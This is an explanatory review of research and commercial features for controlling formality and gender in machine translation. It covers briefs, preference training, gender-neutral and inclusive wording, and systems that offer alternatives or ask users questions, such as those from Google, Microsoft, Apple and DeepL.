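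Merx and colleagues tested briefs in French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese. Gemini 3 Flash scored how well each translation suited its purpose. For Gemma-3-12B, a brief raised the average score from 74.2 to 85.4 out of 100, while the surrounding paragraph lowered it to 71.8. For the 27B model, briefs helped most in conversation (16.5 points) and least in how-to texts (2.5 points).

The extra instructions caused problems for Gemma-3-4B in some languages. In Javanese, the share of responses that were in the wrong language or not translations at all rose from 7.0% to 45.5%. The effect on accuracy is uncertain. When the judge was given the brief, it scored the 27B model's translations slightly better for meaning than translations made without a brief. When the judge wasn't given the brief, it scored the same translations 2.3 points worse in French and 3.4 points worse in Khmer than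 those made without a brief. The worse scores may be due to the judge's lack of context, or to additions in the translations, such as *finalement*.

Few users will write a brief for every text, so the researchers also had models draft one from the surrounding paragraph. For Gemma-4-31B (2026), a drafted brief improved suitability 80% as much as a human-edited one. Drafted briefs worked less well for gender. On sentences whose gender cue was in the previous sentence, Gemma-3-27B was right 60.7% of the time with its own brief, compared with 67.5% when given the paragraph itself. A brief that summarizes tone and audience can easily omit the word that shows a person's gender.

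### Training on preferred and rejected translations

Paired translations can also train a model by comparison. If the user asks for formal language, the formal version is the preferred translation and the informal one is the rejected translation, and the roles reverse for an informal request. Jauregi Unanue, Sadoughi and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-Controlled Translation with Preference Optimization*, first fine-tuned models on the requested versions and then trained them further to minimise this quantity:

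loss = −λ log σ(β log [P(preferred) ÷ P(rejected)]) − (1 − λ) log P(preferred)

P is the probability that the model assigns to a translation, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first part rewards the model for making the preferred version more probable than the rejected one, and the second for making the preferred version probable in absolute terms. β controls the strength of the comparison, and λ controls the balance between the two parts.

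The two versions differ only in a few words, so comparing them shows nothing about general quality. The researchers therefore made a second set of pairs, in which Claude 3 Sonnet wrote candidates for the preferred translation. They kept a candidate only if it had the requested attribute and a higher CometKiwi XXL quality score than the rejected version. The table gives matched accuracy, then the CometKiwi XXL score.

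| System | Formality (CoCoA-MT) | Gender (MT-GenEval) |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 600M (2022), fine-tuned with tags | 96.6%, 0.683 | 94.0%, 0.578 |
| Further trained on the original pairs | 99.2%, 0.667 | 95.9%, 0.562 |
| Further trained on the new pairs | 97.9%, 0.712 | 95.3%, 0.625 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024), instruction only | 84.3%, 0.818 | 93.6%, 0.500 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, with 16 examples | 98.7%, 0.816 | 93.3%, 0.702 |

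The original pairs improved control but lowered quality somewhat, while the new pairs improved both. Part of the quality gain may be an artefact, because the researchers selected the new pairs using the same quality score they report. The model with the new pairs had a slightly lower BLEU score than the fine-tuned model for formality (40.3 against 40.7) and a slightly higher one for gender.

The small model came close to Claude 3 Sonnet in control, but not in quality. When Jauregi Unanue and colleagues counted a translation as a failure if the program couldn't label it, the best formality score fell from 99.2% to 70.3%.

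### Losing the ability to follow instructions

Companies often fine-tune a general language model on paired texts to improve its translations. This can make the model stop responding to requests about formality or gender. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues tested this in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (September 2026), a study led by AppTek, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (2024) and a million Spanish–English sentence pairs.

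When asked for a formal translation of "what is your favorite movie?", the model wrote the formal *su película favorita* before fine-tuning and the informal *tu película favorita* afterwards. The table shows average scores for translation quality (COMET), eight general tests, and following instructions about formality, gender and length.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Translation quality | General tests | Translation instructions |
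|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| Fine-tuned with elastic weight consolidation | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| Fine-tuned with examples of the instructions | 87.0 | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| Same, but with different wording in the examples | 87.0 | 60.9 | 33.7 |

Fine-tuning raised translation quality by one point but cut the instruction score by more than half. Formality accuracy fell to 56.1%, close to the 50% that a model would score if it ignored the request. Gender accuracy, tested by asking for the opposite of the gender in the source, fell to 17.8%. This test shows whether the model follows the instruction or the source text, though the request would be strange in a real translation.

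Elastic weight consolidation, which Saunders and Byrne used to limit forgetting, preserved the model's general abilities but not its ability to follow translation instructions. Scholz and colleagues suggest that translation training keeps changing the parameters used to follow these instructions, because both involve translating. They didn't measure those changes, so this is still a hypothesis.

Adding 1,600 examples of formality and gender instructions recovered most of the loss, but only when the test used the same wording as the training. The model seems to have partly memorised the prompts. A user who phrased the request differently could get a fluent translation at the wrong level of formality, with no sign that the instruction had failed. The study used one model family from 2024, so newer or larger models may be less fragile. The result is still a good reason to test these instructions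 separately, since neither the translation score nor the general tests would have revealed the loss.

### Texts that address several people

A single formality setting works only if everyone in the text should be addressed the same way. Sennrich and colleagues designed their tag to let a user set one level for a whole document, but a film scene may need *du* for one character and *Sie* for another. In their subtitle test, using one level throughout gave a lower BLEU score than using no tag. That test mixed sentences from many films, so the drop would probably be smaller for a business letter.

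A single gender label can cause worse errors by overriding a gender that the source specifies. One test sentence in the study by Jauregi Unanue and colleagues describes a marriage "when she was 17 years old" to someone called Converse. With the masculine label, the Spanish translation uses *él* ("he") for the 17-year-old and the masculine *casado* ("married") for Converse too. This happened because all the pronouns in each training sentence have the same gender. Separate tags for each person, like those of Saunders and colleagues, avoid this problem but require the user to label everyone. A user could also describe each relationship to a language model, though the formality tests here used only one level per sentence.

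A setting also helps only if the user knows there is a choice. An English speaker who writes "I am happy" has no reason to mention gender, and may not know that Spanish has two words for "you". In CoCoA-MT, 12% of the Spanish test sentences and 54% of the Hindi ones also needed a gender that the English left open, so the system would often still choose a gender without telling a user who had chosen formal Hindi.

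## Can the translation leave gender open?

A translator can sometimes avoid choosing a gender. For example, a Spanish translation of "I'm fit" can use *fuerte* ("strong") or *en forma* ("in shape"), which suit any speaker, instead of the masculine *musculoso* or the feminine *musculosa*.

A gender-neutral translation should stay neutral when the source leaves gender open and state the gender when the source gives it. A system that made every sentence neutral would never misgender a doctor, but it would also hide that the doctor is a woman where the source uses "she". *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024), a set of tests for Italian, warns against using neutral wording where a person's gender is known or relevant.

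### Ways to avoid stating a gender

| Method | English | Gendered version | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective with one form for both genders | fit | Spanish *musculoso, musculosa* | *fuerte* |
| Rephrasing | fit | Spanish *musculoso, musculosa* | *en forma* |
| Phrase with "people" | pensioners | German *die Rentner* | *die Menschen in Rente* ("people in retirement") |
| Collective noun | the citizens | Italian *i cittadini* | *tutta la cittadinanza* ("the whole citizenry") |
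| Neuter form | nonsensical | Czech *nesmyslný, nesmyslná* | *nesmyslné* |
| Paired ending | fit | Spanish *musculoso, musculosa* | *musculos(o/a)* |
| New pronoun | they (one person) | French *il, elle* | *iel* |

In a doctoral thesis, Piergentili distinguishes conservative methods, which use the standard language, from innovative ones, which represent non-binary people explicitly. Collective nouns are conservative and *iel* is innovative. *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models* (2024) tests language models on another innovation, new Italian word endings that are neither masculine nor feminine.

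Each method has limits. Czech and Icelandic have a neuter gender, but speakers don't usually apply it to people. Paired endings such as *(o/a)* name two genders instead of leaving gender open. Ordinary rephrasing is the least conspicuous method, but the translator has to find a different wording for each sentence.

### Do systems become neutral when gender is open?

*Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) analyses translations by 21 systems in the 2024 evaluation of WMT, an annual machine translation conference. The test consisted of short passages of dialogue, containing 17,966 adjectives, to be translated into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic. Not every system covered all three languages, so there were 46 combinations of system and language.

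The researchers compared passages that differed only in whether the text gave the gender of the person described. For example, "You're stubborn", said "to him", describes a man. If the line is "I'm stubborn", the gender of the person described is open. They then looked up each translated adjective in a dictionary and calculated:

neutral response = neutral share when gender is open − neutral share when gender is known

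The subtraction matters because the usual translation of an adjective may happen to be neutral. Even when the gender was known, 39% of the Spanish adjectives were neutral, compared with 19% in Czech and Icelandic, because Spanish had more words like *fuerte* for the adjectives in the test.

When "I" or "you" left the gender open, the neutral share changed by no more than 3 points in any system. Most systems wrote more masculine forms instead. In Czech, Llama 3 70B's masculine share rose from 45% to 77%, and its feminine share fell from 35% to 3%. A few systems wrote more feminine forms, such as CUNI-MH, whose feminine share in Czech rose from 43% to 60%.

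The researchers also tested singular "they", which signals more deliberately that the writer isn't giving a gender. They identified five combinations that responded with more neutral forms:

| System (2024) | Language | Neutral, gender known | Neutral, "they" | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | Icelandic | 22% | 40% | Paired endings |
| Aya 23 | Icelandic | 30% | 38% | Neuter forms, rephrasing |
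| CUNI-GA | Czech | 20% | 28% | One-form adjectives |
| Online-W (unnamed commercial service) | Czech | 19% | 27% | One-form adjectives |
| Unbabel-Tower | Czech | 19% | 27% | One-form adjectives |

No system responded in Spanish. The five responses are weaker evidence than they look. This part of the test had only 176 adjectives with "they", so a rise of 7 points is about 13 adjectives. Claude 3.5's larger rise came entirely from endings such as *(ur)*, which offer a masculine and a feminine form, while its use of the other neutral methods fell by about 4 points. Dawkins and colleagues count such endings as an attempt at neutrality but acknowledge that they aren't fully neutral.

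Another part of the test suggests why switching is rare. The researchers added adverbs with gender associations, such as "gently" or "brusquely", to lines spoken by "I". In Czech, Claude 3.5 used masculine forms for 78% of adjectives with masculine adverbs and 48% with feminine ones, but the neutral share barely changed (16% and 17%). Dawkins and colleagues infer that systems choose the adjective first and its gender second. If so, a system that has chosen *musculoso* or *musculosa* in Spanish won't replace it with *fuerte*, which has the same form for both genders.

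A gender-neutral form can still carry a stereotype. Some systems translated "thick" with a word for "dumb" when the context suggested a man and a word for "fat" when it suggested a woman. If each word has the same form for men and women, the test would count both translations as neutral.

These are 2024 systems, and all have newer competitors. Dawkins and colleagues also tried Claude 3.7 and ChatGPT informally. Both chatbots used masculine forms when simply asked to translate, and wrote neutral versions only when the researchers reminded them that gender isn't binary. A few examples can't show how often this happens, but they show that the chatbots could write neutral forms when asked. The larger tests described below also used models from 2024 or earlier.

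### Can instructions make a model neutral at the right time?

GeNTE tests both requirements on 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament, paired with Italian translations. Half of the English sentences specify gender and half leave it open. Professional translators replaced the gendered Italian wording with neutral alternatives. According to *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024), the creators made sure that a neutral translation was possible for every person whose gender was open, so a system can't fail merely because Italian has no suitable wording.

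Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, extended the collection to Spanish, German and Greek and named it mGeNTE. They tested five language models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi 4 14B. The prompt explained when to be neutral and gave two gendered and two neutral examples. Each model had to label the English sentence "gendered" or "neutral" before translating it.

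The models labelled sentences well, with average F1 scores from 0.88 for Llama 3.1 and Phi 4 to 0.94 for Llama 3.3. They also usually translated the gendered sentences correctly. But after labelling a sentence "neutral", they often wrote a gendered translation anyway, in many cases more than half the time. Qwen did best overall, and results were worst for Italian and Greek.

Adding a system instruction and a list of neutral methods helped, especially with the larger models. Without them, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models.

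Savoldi and colleagues then estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to Qwen's output. The label depended mostly on the task description, while neutral translations depended more on the list of methods and the neutral examples. The label contributed about as much to wrongly gendered translations as to neutral ones, so it seems to have had little influence on the translation that followed.

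The high labelling scores may also exaggerate how much the models understood. Every gendered sentence in mGeNTE contains a cue such as "he" or "Mrs", and no neutral sentence does. A model could get the labels right by looking for those words, without working out whom they refer to.

The researchers used GPT-4o (August 2024 version) to score the translations. It counted a sentence as neutral only if every mention of a person was neutral. On 1,000 translations that people had labelled, GPT-4o was right 92% of the time, ranging from 89% in German and Greek to 96% in Spanish. Qwen 2.5 72B, which anyone can download and run, was right 85% of the time. Errors at these rates could hide small differences between models, but not the large gap between labelling and translating.

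Training may work better than instructions alone. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) reports that tuning models on inclusive Polish taught them to use it without making their translations worse overall. The paper also found that standard quality scores don't measure inclusiveness. Developers who rely on those scores would not notice the improvement.

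### Singular "they" in French

*FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) tested new inclusive French forms, such as *iel* and *un.e ingénieur.e* ("an engineer"), instead of ordinary neutral wording. It has 806 sentences about 62 occupations, each with a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive French translation.

The researchers tried four prompts. One only asked for a translation. Another told the model that it was free of gender bias and "LGBTQA+ friendly", a third described the inclusive forms, and the fourth did both. The table shows how many of the 806 inclusive sentences were translated with at least one inclusive form.

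| Model | Simple request | "Without gender bias" | Forms described | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (2024) | 5 | 9 | 29 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1 | 4 | 10 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 0 | 19 | 12 | 86 |

The best result is under 11%, but the prompts make it hard to interpret. The description of the forms told models to use them "only if explicitly requested" and otherwise to use the ordinary masculine or feminine. Read literally, this gave models little reason to write *iel*. Jourdan and colleagues added the restriction because, without it, the models tended to make every sentence inclusive. The models could therefore produce the forms, but they didn't use them at the right times. The count also misses translations that avoid gender through ordinary wording.

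In a separate check on 246 sentences containing "they", Gemma 2 2B mostly translated the pronoun as plural, usually *ils*, although it referred to one person. It still did so in nearly half the sentences when the prompt encouraged inclusive language. The researchers acknowledge that some of the sentences can be read either way, but say that most can't. Translating a singular "they" as plural is an error in interpreting the English, so a list of French pronouns won't fix it.

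### Pronouns such as "xe"

In 2023, commercial services had even more trouble with neopronouns. *What about em?* (Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues, 2023) used Google Translate, Bing and DeepL to translate 164 English sentences into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian (DeepL didn't offer Farsi). The sentences used "he", "she", "they" and neopronouns, including "xe", "ey" and some based on nouns, numbers or emoji.

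The services copied "xe" and "ey" unchanged about 58% of the time. This may be acceptable, since some people want to keep their pronoun in every language. When the services translated these two pronouns, they used a gendered pronoun in 56% of cases. Some other translations were nonsense. In German, "Olivia found eir ring" became *Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring*, as if "Eir" were a type of ring.

The researchers also tested the Danish neutral pronoun *hen*. English has an easy equivalent in "they", but none of the services ever used it, and about 72% of the translations had "he".

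Lauscher and colleagues also surveyed 44 people, recruited mainly through LGBTQ+ groups, about how they would want their pronouns translated. The most popular answer was a matching pronoun in the target language, but many preferred to avoid pronouns or copy the original. German speakers also suggested several ways to translate "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy". They repeated Liam's name, wrote *die Person* ("the person"), used the new pronoun *dey*, or dropped the second pronoun:

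*Liam erhielt eine gute Note und war deshalb froh.* ("Liam received a good grade and was therefore happy.")

This last version is ordinary German and doesn't require choosing a new pronoun. The researchers recommend letting users choose where possible, and otherwise using wording that avoids gender.

### Rewriting a finished translation

After a text has been translated, a rewriter can make it gender-fair. *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text* (Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues, 2023) uses "gender-fair" for wording that marks all genders, as opposed to neutral wording, which marks none. Its German rewriter uses a star, changing *Leiter* ("leader") to `Leiter*in`. *GeNRe* (2025), a rewriter for French, uses collective nouns instead.

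Writing rules for German is difficult. *Leiter* can also mean "ladder", so a program needs to know whether the word refers to a person. Amrhein and colleagues avoided this problem by creating their training data in reverse:

1. They collected real German sentences that already had gender-fair forms.
2. An ordinary translation system translated the sentences into English and back into German. In a sample of 100, about 90% of the gender-fair forms came back as masculine.
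3. They trained the rewriter to turn the masculine versions back into the originals.

Each training pair thus had the translation system's masculine-default output as its input and text that people had already written as its target. The researchers also fine-tuned the translation system to produce more feminine forms, so that the rewriter would learn to change those too.

The table shows the word error rate, or roughly how many words differed from a correct gender-fair version.

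| System | Sentences that needed changes | Sentences that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| Rule-based rewriter (2022) | 15.0% | 0.2% |
| Trained rewriter (2023) | 13.2% | 0.2% |

The trained rewriter still made many mistakes, so the researchers asked 294 volunteers to rate six paragraphs for gender-fairness on a scale from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 1.79, the rewriter's versions 2.93 and human rewrites 3.98. When asked separately, 68% of the volunteers disagreed that an error-free text without gender-fair wording is better than a gender-fair one with errors. But the researchers recruited the volunteers through groups that oppose gender discrimination, so the result doesn't show what German readers in general prefer.

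This approach also fails the second requirement. The rewriter's only input is the German text, which doesn't show whether *Leiterin* comes from an English "she" or from a guess by the translation system. It was designed to change both, even when the word refers to a real person. Amrhein and colleagues defend this by arguing that the gender in a machine translation may be wrong. That makes sense when the source is unavailable, but a component inside a translation system could check the source first.

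### Is the masculine already neutral?

All of these methods assume that masculine wording needs replacing when gender is open. Some people reject that assumption because they regard the masculine as grammatically generic. Jourdan and colleagues disagree with them, and attribute part of the masculine default to a French tradition of treating the masculine as neutral, in line with the Académie française's recommendations.

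Usage partly supports this view. In the half of mGeNTE that leaves gender open, the gendered words in the original translations are mostly masculine plurals for mixed or unspecified groups. The translations come from official European Parliament texts, where such plurals were evidently an accepted way to refer to everyone.

Neutral wording can also change a sentence's meaning, even when a professional translator writes it. One English sentence in mGeNTE begins "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". One translator's neutral Spanish version begins *Hay pensionistas que están a favor*, "There are pensioners who are in favour". This avoids the masculine article *los*, but it turns a claim about pensioners in general into a claim about some of them. Another translator's neutral version kept the general meaning by using *las personas pensionistas*.

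Translators also often choose different neutral wordings. When three translators neutralised the same sentences for mGeNTE, their versions were all identical in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language. This variation is harmless in a speech but inconvenient in a contract, where a term should stay the same throughout.

The main evidence on the other side comes from experiments on how readers interpret masculine forms. Jourdan and colleagues cite a 2012 French study by Gygax and colleagues, which found that readers struggle to link masculine role names to women. Amrhein and colleagues cite research showing that inclusive language makes women more visible and encourages young people to consider occupations associated with another gender. They also cite a 2019 study by Friedrich and Heise as evidence that gender-fair texts are no harder to understand.

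The two sides are partly answering different questions. Spanish grammar lets a writer use *los pensionistas* to include women, but a reader may still picture men. The grammatical convention therefore doesn't show that the masculine is neutral in its effect on readers. The experiments also don't show that every neutral wording is clear, since clarity depends on the sentence.

Whether neutral wording sounds natural also depends on the setting. *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* notes that GeNTE's texts come from formal, institutional settings, where neutral language is most accepted. *Tutta la cittadinanza* sounds natural in a parliamentary speech, but a stiff phrase like *¿Sientes cansancio?* would be odd in a message to a friend.

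## How well do systems work that show alternatives or ask the user?

A translation system that can't tell whether "the doctor" is a woman can show both a feminine and a masculine translation, or ask the user, instead of picking a gender or finding a neutral wording. Google, Microsoft, Apple and DeepL have all built features like this since 2018.

Precision and recall describe how well a system shows alternatives. Precision is the share of the alternatives shown that are correct, and recall is the share of ambiguous sentences for which the user gets correct alternatives. A system with high precision and low recall rarely shows a wrong alternative, but it still translates most ambiguous sentences without telling the user that it made a choice.

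### Google's first method

*Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) announced that the service would show both feminine and masculine translations of single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Google Translate would do the same for phrases and sentences from Turkish into English, so *o bir doktor* would produce both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

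For single words, Google added gender labels to its dictionary. Sentences needed three steps, which Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes:

1. **Detect.** A classifier judges whether the Turkish leaves gender open. A list of pronouns isn't enough, because *Biliyor mu?* has no pronoun but can mean "Does he know?" or "Does she know?" Google trained the classifier on thousands of examples that people had labelled.
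2. **Generate.** If gender is open, the translation model gets three requests: one with a feminine tag, one with a masculine tag and one with no tag. It produced the requested gender 99% of the time.
3. **Check.** The system shows both versions only if they differ in nothing but gender. If one has "really" where the other has "actually", the user sees just the default translation.

Johnson estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous and that recall was around 60%. At those rates, about 100 of every 1,000 Turkish queries would be ambiguous, and about 40 of those would still get a single translation.

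### Translating first and rewriting afterwards

In April 2020 Google replaced this method for Turkish and extended the feature to Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, gives two reasons. The masculine and feminine translations often differed in wording as well as gender, so the system failed to show them for up to 40% of eligible queries. Each new source language also needed its own classifier and a lot of labelled data.

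The new system translates the sentence once. If the translation uses "he" or "she" where the source is gender-neutral, a rewriter produces a version with the other gender, and a final check confirms that nothing else has changed. Because the rewriter starts from the finished translation, the two versions are much less likely to differ in ways unrelated to gender, such as an added "actually".

To train the rewriter, Google used a program to swap the gendered pronouns in ordinary English sentences. When a pronoun had two possible replacements, as "her" can become "him" or "his", a language model chose the more plausible sentence. After training on millions of pairs of original and swapped sentences, the rewriter produced the requested gender 99% of the time. When Google Translate showed alternatives, it was right to do so 97% of the time on average.

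Google also reported a measure called bias reduction. It counts a translation as biased if it makes a gender choice that the source doesn't specify:

bias reduction = (old share of biased translations − new share) ÷ old share

If the old system is biased in 90% of cases and the new one in 45%, the reduction is 50%. For Turkish, the reduction rose from 60% with the 2018 method to 95% with the rewriter. For the other three languages, it was at least 90%. If both Turkish figures use the same starting point, then for every 100 biased translations Google Translate made before 2018, the 2018 method left 40 and the rewriter left 5.

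These are Google's own figures, and Johnson doesn't describe the test sentences. They also measure only what appears on the screen, not whether users noticed the second translation or picked the right one.

Google's help page still described the feature in June 2026. It covered single words in several languages, and short phrases and sentences in fewer. Users sometimes see the message "Gender-specific translations are limited", which tells them that they may be seeing only one gender where others are possible, but doesn't supply the missing version.

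### Microsoft's feature and the GATE tests

In March 2023, Bing began offering masculine and feminine translations from English into Spanish, French and Italian. Microsoft's *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* gives the example "The lawyer met her driver at the hotel lobby". "Her" shows that the lawyer is female, so only "driver" should have alternative translations.

The system first looks for people whose gender is not specified in the English. It builds candidate rewrites from a table of masculine and feminine word forms and discards those that break the rules of agreement. A translation model then scores the remaining candidates against the English. If none scores close to the original translation, the user sees only the original translation.

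To test the rewriter, linguists collected around 2,000 English sentences for each target language (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2023, *GATE*). Every sentence mentions at least one person whose gender is unspecified in English but marked in the translation. The linguists aimed for variety and difficulty, so the results probably understate performance on everyday text.

| Target language | Masculine to feminine: precision, recall | Feminine to masculine: precision, recall |
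|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95%, 40% | 97%, 50% |
| French | 91%, 27% | 97%, 28% |
| Italian | 91%, 32% | 96%, 47% |

The rewriter rarely made mistakes but missed at least half of the sentences. It was worse at producing feminine versions, which users need more often because the first translation is usually masculine. It missed some sentences because, to keep it fast, the system skipped any with more than 20 words.

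Those tests started from human translations. The researchers also ran 200 of the sentences through Microsoft's whole English-to-Spanish system and through an unnamed online service with a similar feature. Microsoft's system had a precision of 97% and a recall of 41%. The other service had a precision of 96% but a recall of only 14%.

This is a rare test of such a feature by someone other than its maker, though the tester was a competitor. It was also lenient, because the researchers didn't count it as a miss when the service gave just one translation of a sentence that mentioned several people whose gender was left open. Google's 95% for Turkish isn't comparable with either recall figure, because changing the gender of a sentence is much easier in English than in Spanish.

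Rarrick and colleagues give two examples from Google Translate, dated 6 March 2023. For "The director was astonished by the response of the community", it gave only a translation with a masculine "director". For "I'd rather be a nurse than a lawyer", it gave two translations, but "nurse" was feminine in both.

Microsoft's announcement is now more than three years old, and Bing's feature may have changed since.

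### Rewriting with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The same group at Microsoft then tried general language models as rewriters in *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2023). They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) English sentences, translated from Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian, in which only pronouns showed gender.

One approach is to ask the model for a version with "they" first. "Her" can correspond to either "him" or "his", but the neutral version uses "them" for the first and "their" for the second. A lookup table is then enough to produce the masculine and feminine versions from the neutral one.

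With five examples in the prompt, 97% to 99% of the neutral versions matched the human reference exactly, depending on the language, compared with 94% to 96% for an earlier rule-based rewriter. For the masculine and feminine versions, the new method reached about 99% in every language. Many of GPT-3.5's errors were unrelated to gender. For example, it changed the tense when it rewrote "I have never heard of him" as "I had never heard of them".

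Nouns are harder because the rewriter has to check whether the source specifies their gender. For example, "He asked his sister if she would visit" could translate a Turkish sentence with either *kardeş* ("sibling") or *kız kardeş* ("sister"). With *kardeş*, the translation makes two unsupported choices, the gender of the person asking and the gender of the sibling. With *kız kardeş*, "sister" is correct and only "he" and "his" are open.

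*GATE X-E* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 (2023) both the source and the translation. The first two columns show how often GPT-4 correctly turned a masculine translation into a feminine one. The last column shows how often it left the translation unchanged when the source specified everyone's gender.

| Source language | Only pronouns show gender | Gendered nouns involved | No change needed |
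|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 96% | 60% | 87% |
| Finnish | 97% | 54% | 89% |
| Hungarian | 96% | 68% | 84% |
| Persian | 99% | 68% | 54% |

The scoring accepts only exact matches, so "Ms. Müller" counts as wrong if the reference has "Mrs. Müller". Even so, a Turkish annotator who went through the errors found that the most common one in sentences with gendered nouns was GPT-4 failing to change a noun it should have changed. Both models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

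### When a sentence mentions several people

If the source text leaves the gender of both people in "He asked his sister if she would visit" open, and each can be masculine, feminine or neutral, there are nine possible translations. With *n* such people, there are 2ⁿ versions if the system offers two genders and 3ⁿ if it also offers a neutral form.

| People of open gender | Versions, two genders | Versions, with neutral | Separate choices |
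|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 4 |

A choice between familiar and polite "you" would double the number of versions again. Few users would want to compare 16 nearly identical sentences, so earlier systems showed only two, one with everybody masculine and one with everybody feminine. When a sentence mentions two people, this omits half of the possibilities, those in which one person is masculine and the other feminine.

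The last column suggests a better design, in which the user makes one choice per person. Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, developed this at Apple. For "The secretary was angry with the boss", their model writes a single Spanish sentence with both forms wherever gender matters:

(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

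Three pairs of forms allow eight combinations, but four are ungrammatical, such as *el secretario* with *enojada*. The model therefore also links each pair to an English word, the first two to "secretary" and the third to "boss". Making the secretary a woman then changes the noun, its article and the adjective together.

Few training texts come in this format, so the researchers converted ordinary ones. One program found the people whose gender the English leaves open. Another made an all-masculine and an all-feminine version of the existing translation, changing only the gendered forms. The researchers merged the two versions, and a third program added the links. A translation model trained on the result produces the alternatives in one pass, so it doesn't need a separate detector or rewriter, which would slow it down.

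Their test combined GATE with sentences from MT-GenEval in which the gender is clear, so it also penalises unnecessary alternatives. The table shows how well the model judged which sentences needed alternatives, and how often it linked a pair of forms to the right person.

| Target language | Precision | Recall | Correct links |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 86.7% | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| Spanish | 94.3% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
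| French | 87.3% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Portuguese | 92.2% | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Russian | 80.7% | 77.2% | 91.0% |
| Italian | 93.7% | 89.4% | 94.6% |

These scores don't show that every form was right. In Spanish, only 62% of the model's pairs matched the reference. Much of the mismatch is probably due to different wording, because 88% matched when the conversion programs added pairs to a human translation. General translation quality stayed the same in German and Spanish and fell by 0.3 to 0.7 BLEU points in the other languages.

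The researchers also compared their conversion method with Microsoft's rewriter on GATE. For masculine to feminine in French, their method had much higher recall (72.5% versus 27%) and slightly lower precision (89.3% versus 91%). Microsoft's 20-word limit explains little of the difference in recall, since at most 12% of the French sentences with one person of unspecified gender were longer. In Italian, their method also had higher recall (58.8% versus 32%), but its precision was much lower (78.7% versus 91%).

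All of these results come from Apple, but it published the test data, so others can repeat the comparison. The results are for research models, not the Translate app. Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity* says the same underlying method powers a "grammatical gender" feature that was added to the app with iOS 17, for English into Spanish, French and Portuguese. The Translate instructions in Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 don't mention the feature, but they are short and may omit it, so it is unclear whether the app still has it.

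### Asking about the source text

Even when both alternatives are correct, they are hard to use for someone who can't read the target language. Google labels its two translations "feminine" and "masculine". In Fairslator's *Google Translate versus gender bias*, Měchura objects that many people don't know these grammatical terms, and that the labels don't show who they refer to. With "How do you like your new doctor?", "feminine" could describe the doctor, the listener or the speaker.

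Fairslator, Měchura's own tool, takes a finished translation from a service such as Google or DeepL and scans it for choices the source text doesn't support. It then asks the user a question, such as "Who is the doctor? A man or a woman?", and rewrites the translation to fit the answer. The question uses a word from the source, so the user doesn't need to know German or Czech. The tool relies on rules written by hand, which Měchura says took a few afternoons.

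One of Měchura's examples is a sentence about a nurse who keeps trying to save a patient after the doctor has given up. It could have eight German translations, but his tool, Fairslator, needs to ask only three questions to choose among them. Měchura reports that Google's feature tends to return a single translation for sentences like this, while Fairslator doesn't. He adds that he hasn't done a proper comparative evaluation, so this is a developer's impression of his own tool and a competitor's. Fairslator's published timeline ends in October 2024.

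### DeepL's Clarify

In March 2025 DeepL, a much larger service, began asking users questions through a feature called Clarify. ITdaily's *DeepL introduces Clarify for more accurate translations* reported that at launch the feature was available only to paying users and only between English and German.

DeepL's *How we made Clarify* describes how the company's language experts collected examples of questions worth asking, which the team sorted into types. Many were about gender, some about formality, and others about words with several meanings. Clarify can also ask about idioms, abbreviations and names that foreign readers may not recognise, such as a local newspaper's. Dates can also be ambiguous. DeepL's *Context matters! Introducing Clarify, your on-demand translation expert* gives the example of 03/04/2025, which an American probably means as 4 March and a German would normally read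 as 3 April.

Because Clarify could ask so many questions, its designers worried about overwhelming people. They used feedback on prototypes to find questions that it shouldn't have asked and others that it had missed. Clarify also groups related questions, so a document that mentions the same lawyer many times doesn't repeat the same question. The designers chose this over translating a whole text and then presenting every question at once.

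Speed was another problem. Early prototypes took 20 seconds to come up with questions, and the released version takes about two.

The team's account gives no precision or recall figures and doesn't say how many questions users answer or skip. For general quality, DeepL reported in spring 2026 that it won 94% of its comparisons with competing systems, based on 48,000 blind tests it had commissioned. It gave no separate results for ambiguous passages, so the figure doesn't show how well Clarify works.

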